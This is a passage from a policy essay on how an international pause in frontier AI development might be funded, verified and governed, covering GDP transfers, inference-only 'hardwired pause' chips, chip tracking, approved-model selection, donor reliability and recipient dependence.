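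*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates that funding a transfer of 11% of US GDP at roughly the present level of taxation would require AI to make automation 5 to 7 times as productive on the tasks it can perform. If the government captured 33% of the income from AI instead of about 15%, automation would need to be only 3.2 times as productive.

A smaller transfer of 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion, would require only about 1.15 times present productivity under Nayebi's formula. That sum would give each of the 700 million poorest people more than $400 a year. So the economy could plausibly generate the money. But Nayebi models a transfer within one country, and American voters would have to agree to send this money abroad rather than keep it.

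A levy on current sales could at least continue during a pause. One analyst told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown in growth.

### Making restraint cheaper

In October 2026, a team of more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which aimed to reduce the cost of restraint rather than compensate countries for it. Developers train a model once and then run it for customers, and current AI chips can do both. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones.

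Three of the team's members, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the idea in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. One type of chip would have an approved model's design and parameters built into its circuits. As these chips became available, governments would phase out the older ones. Existing uses of AI could continue, so each country would lose only what newer models would have added. In the English version, published by Mint, they suggest that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for declared research.

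The team thinks such a pause could last about ten years. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the plan assumes the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing too. The two countries would then control new chips through the few companies needed to make them. For example, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a separate study of verification, also judges a halt in production feasible. It cites ASML, TSMC's dominance in packaging advanced chips, and the three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory those chips use.

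Existing chips are a harder problem. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them, according to the team's analysis. Krueger co-wrote the analysis and runs a campaign group that wants an AI moratorium. Fithian is confident the chips can be found because businesses record such expensive equipment when they buy it and when they claim tax deductions on it.

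Even a tiny share of chips missed by inspectors could matter after a few years. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 20 million training-capable chips and inspectors miss 0.1% of them, or 20,000. If better training methods halve the number of chips needed each year, those 20,000 could repeat the Astra run after about 2.3 years. However, a cheat would have to gather all the missing chips in secret, and the result would only match an old model. Training methods would probably also improve more slowly if few researchers could test them.

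*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two rivals and finds a much shorter limit. The pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and cheaper monitoring extends it to 31.8. A hardwired pause might well last longer than in Gan's example because it would slow the growth in training capacity that drives these results, though better methods would still have some of the same effect.

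The plan saves more money for some businesses than for others. On the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, the Los Angeles Times reported. Chipmakers could sell inference-only chips, and a pause would make chips built around one model more attractive because the model would not soon become outdated. But customers that expect no better model for ten years may replace their chips less often.

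### Who would choose the approved models

Someone would have to decide which models the new chips may run. Holliday mentions models that have passed safety standards, and a scientific panel could help write the tests. But test results don't determine how much risk is acceptable or how many models to approve. The United States and China would have the strongest claim to decide, because the pause could not work without them and their companies make nearly all the models that might be approved.

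An approved list could therefore work like the NPT's cut-off date. A developer that finished a model in time would have customers for a decade, while one that finished a year late would have to wait. India's planned models could come too late. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Unlike the NPT, the pause would bind the leaders too, but it would still preserve their lead.

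Users could also lose out. If engineers build a model's parameters into a circuit, a university in Rwanda can't retrain it to improve its Kinyarwanda. The university could give the model local documents or wait for another version of the chip. Researchers who now adapt models on a few older chips might lose those chips in the phase-out and then depend on whoever ran the scientific preserves.

Governments could address part of this objection before the pause began. They could approve several models from different countries, including open-weight ones, and give developers time to improve them in neglected languages. They could also cap prices and reserve time in the preserves for scientists from poor countries. Each would make the pause slightly more expensive or slightly harder to monitor, but they would cost far less than compensating everyone for losing AI altogether.

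### Promises that outlast a government

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur nuclear plant with fuel for thirty years. Congress passed a stricter export law in 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, and the shipments soon stopped. Donors also break promises without such provocation. In 2015 Britain wrote into law a target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. It cut spending to 0.5% in 2021 and announced in 2025 a further cut to 0.3%.

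A sensible recipient will discount a donor's promises for the risk that payments stop. Suppose a donor pledges $1 billion a year for ten years, with a 10% chance each year that it stops for good before paying. The recipient can expect about $5.9 billion of the promised $10 billion. The donor could pay everything in advance, but then the recipient could take the money and abandon restraint. An escrow account would protect both. The donor would deposit the money with a neutral body, which would release part of it each year after inspectors confirmed that the recipient had kept to the agreed limits.

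A windfall clause depends less on who wins an election, because it binds a company. But legislators could override it, and the company might move its profits to a business that never signed. Token taxes mostly avoid the risk of a broken promise, because the country where people use AI collects the money itself. Under a hardwired pause, the restraint itself could be abandoned. A new American president could order factories to make training-capable chips again, although they would need time to produce enough, which would give China some warning.

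### Sharing access without spreading danger

India used a donated reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear test, and donated AI chips could also be misused. Data centers full of these chips could train a dangerous model, and inspectors would have to monitor them for years. A supplier that instead offers access through its own servers can look for misuse and cut off offenders. Sharing cash or tax revenue spreads the least AI capability, though the recipient government can spend the money on chips.

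Dennis and colleagues reply that many useful things carry little risk. They would start immediately with basic digital infrastructure and with tools for development aims such as health and education. This answer is reasonable for narrow tools. A program that only reads eye scans does not help its owner train a frontier model, whereas a research reactor produces plutonium as it runs. The answer is weaker for general-purpose models, because the same system can help both nurses and hackers.

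Inference-only chips would let a supplier share computing power without sharing the ability to train a frontier model, which makes them much safer to give away than ordinary AI chips. But people could still misuse the approved model built into them. If testers found a serious flaw after factories had made a million chips, engineers could put software filters around the model, but they could not simply change it. The tests before approval would therefore have to be stricter than those developers now use for models they can update.

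### What money does not buy

Many governments asked for a vote on the rules as well as money, and money is a poor substitute for a vote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their reasons include human rights, the luck of where people are born, and the shared knowledge that every inventor draws on. They distinguish this claim from a right to help decide how the technology is governed, so a country could receive its full share of the benefits and still have no say in the rules.

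Their argument also raises a difficulty for conditional access. If people already have a claim to the benefits, a supplier that withholds those benefits until their government signs a treaty is putting a condition on something it already owes them. The supplier can reply that it shouldn't send dangerous systems to a country without safeguards. That would justify safety conditions, but not demands for UN votes or exclusive contracts with the supplier's companies.

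Donors could give recipients votes as well as money. The ozone fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and an AI fund could copy that split. A body that approved models for a hardwired pause could also reserve seats for countries that use AI but don't build it. Those seats would probably matter more than seats on a fund, because they would carry influence over the technology itself. For the same reason, Washington and Beijing would be less willing to offer them.

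Payments to poor countries do even less to address the rivalry between the United States and China. In September 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported that the Chinese newspaper Global Times had called Amodei's plan for slower development a Cold War method of preserving American superiority. On 30 November Amodei wrote that a pause, which would go further than his plan, was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

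Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes that passage and disagrees. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then seek an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The two men disagree about the danger and about how China would respond, and neither says much about compensation.

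Besides money, reassurance might help. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became dominant in AI, it could share some benefits with its rivals to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The leader can also take some reassurance from Gan's model, in which a follower learns partly from the leader and this help fades as the gap closes. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead longer than the size of its lead alone suggests. If that is right, the United States would need less compensation for a pause than its officials might assume. But the Chinese government could conclude that it would gain less ground from the pause than it had hoped.

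### Recipients who cannot leave

A country that plans its clinics and schools around donated AI may be worse off than before if the donor withdraws it, as Dennis and colleagues point out. A donor can also attach conditions that keep the recipient dependent, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use one company's cloud. It could then threaten to cut off the service during an unrelated dispute. These risks are greatest with subsidised subscriptions and smallest with cash, which a government can spend with any supplier.

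Irwin and colleagues fear that governments living on AI revenue would neglect their citizens, as some oil states do, because they would no longer need people's work and taxes. They give this as a reason to pass token taxes early, while governments still depend on workers. But a government that relied on those taxes might hesitate to restrict the companies that paid them. An international fund could have a similar effect if it sent large sums to a ministry that answered mainly to the donors.

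Recipients can partly protect themselves by asking for models they can download, contracts with more than one supplier, long notice before any withdrawal, and training for local engineers. A group of countries would have a better chance of getting these terms than one country alone.

Under the hardwired pause, a chip with a model built into it could keep working whatever the supplier decided, unless its designers added a remote lock. Its owner would be safer from a cut-off than a customer who rents the same model from abroad, but could do little to develop it further. India would probably reject that exchange for the reasons it rejected the NPT. Zambia, which has asked for engineers, technicians and institutions, might accept it if the offer included those too.
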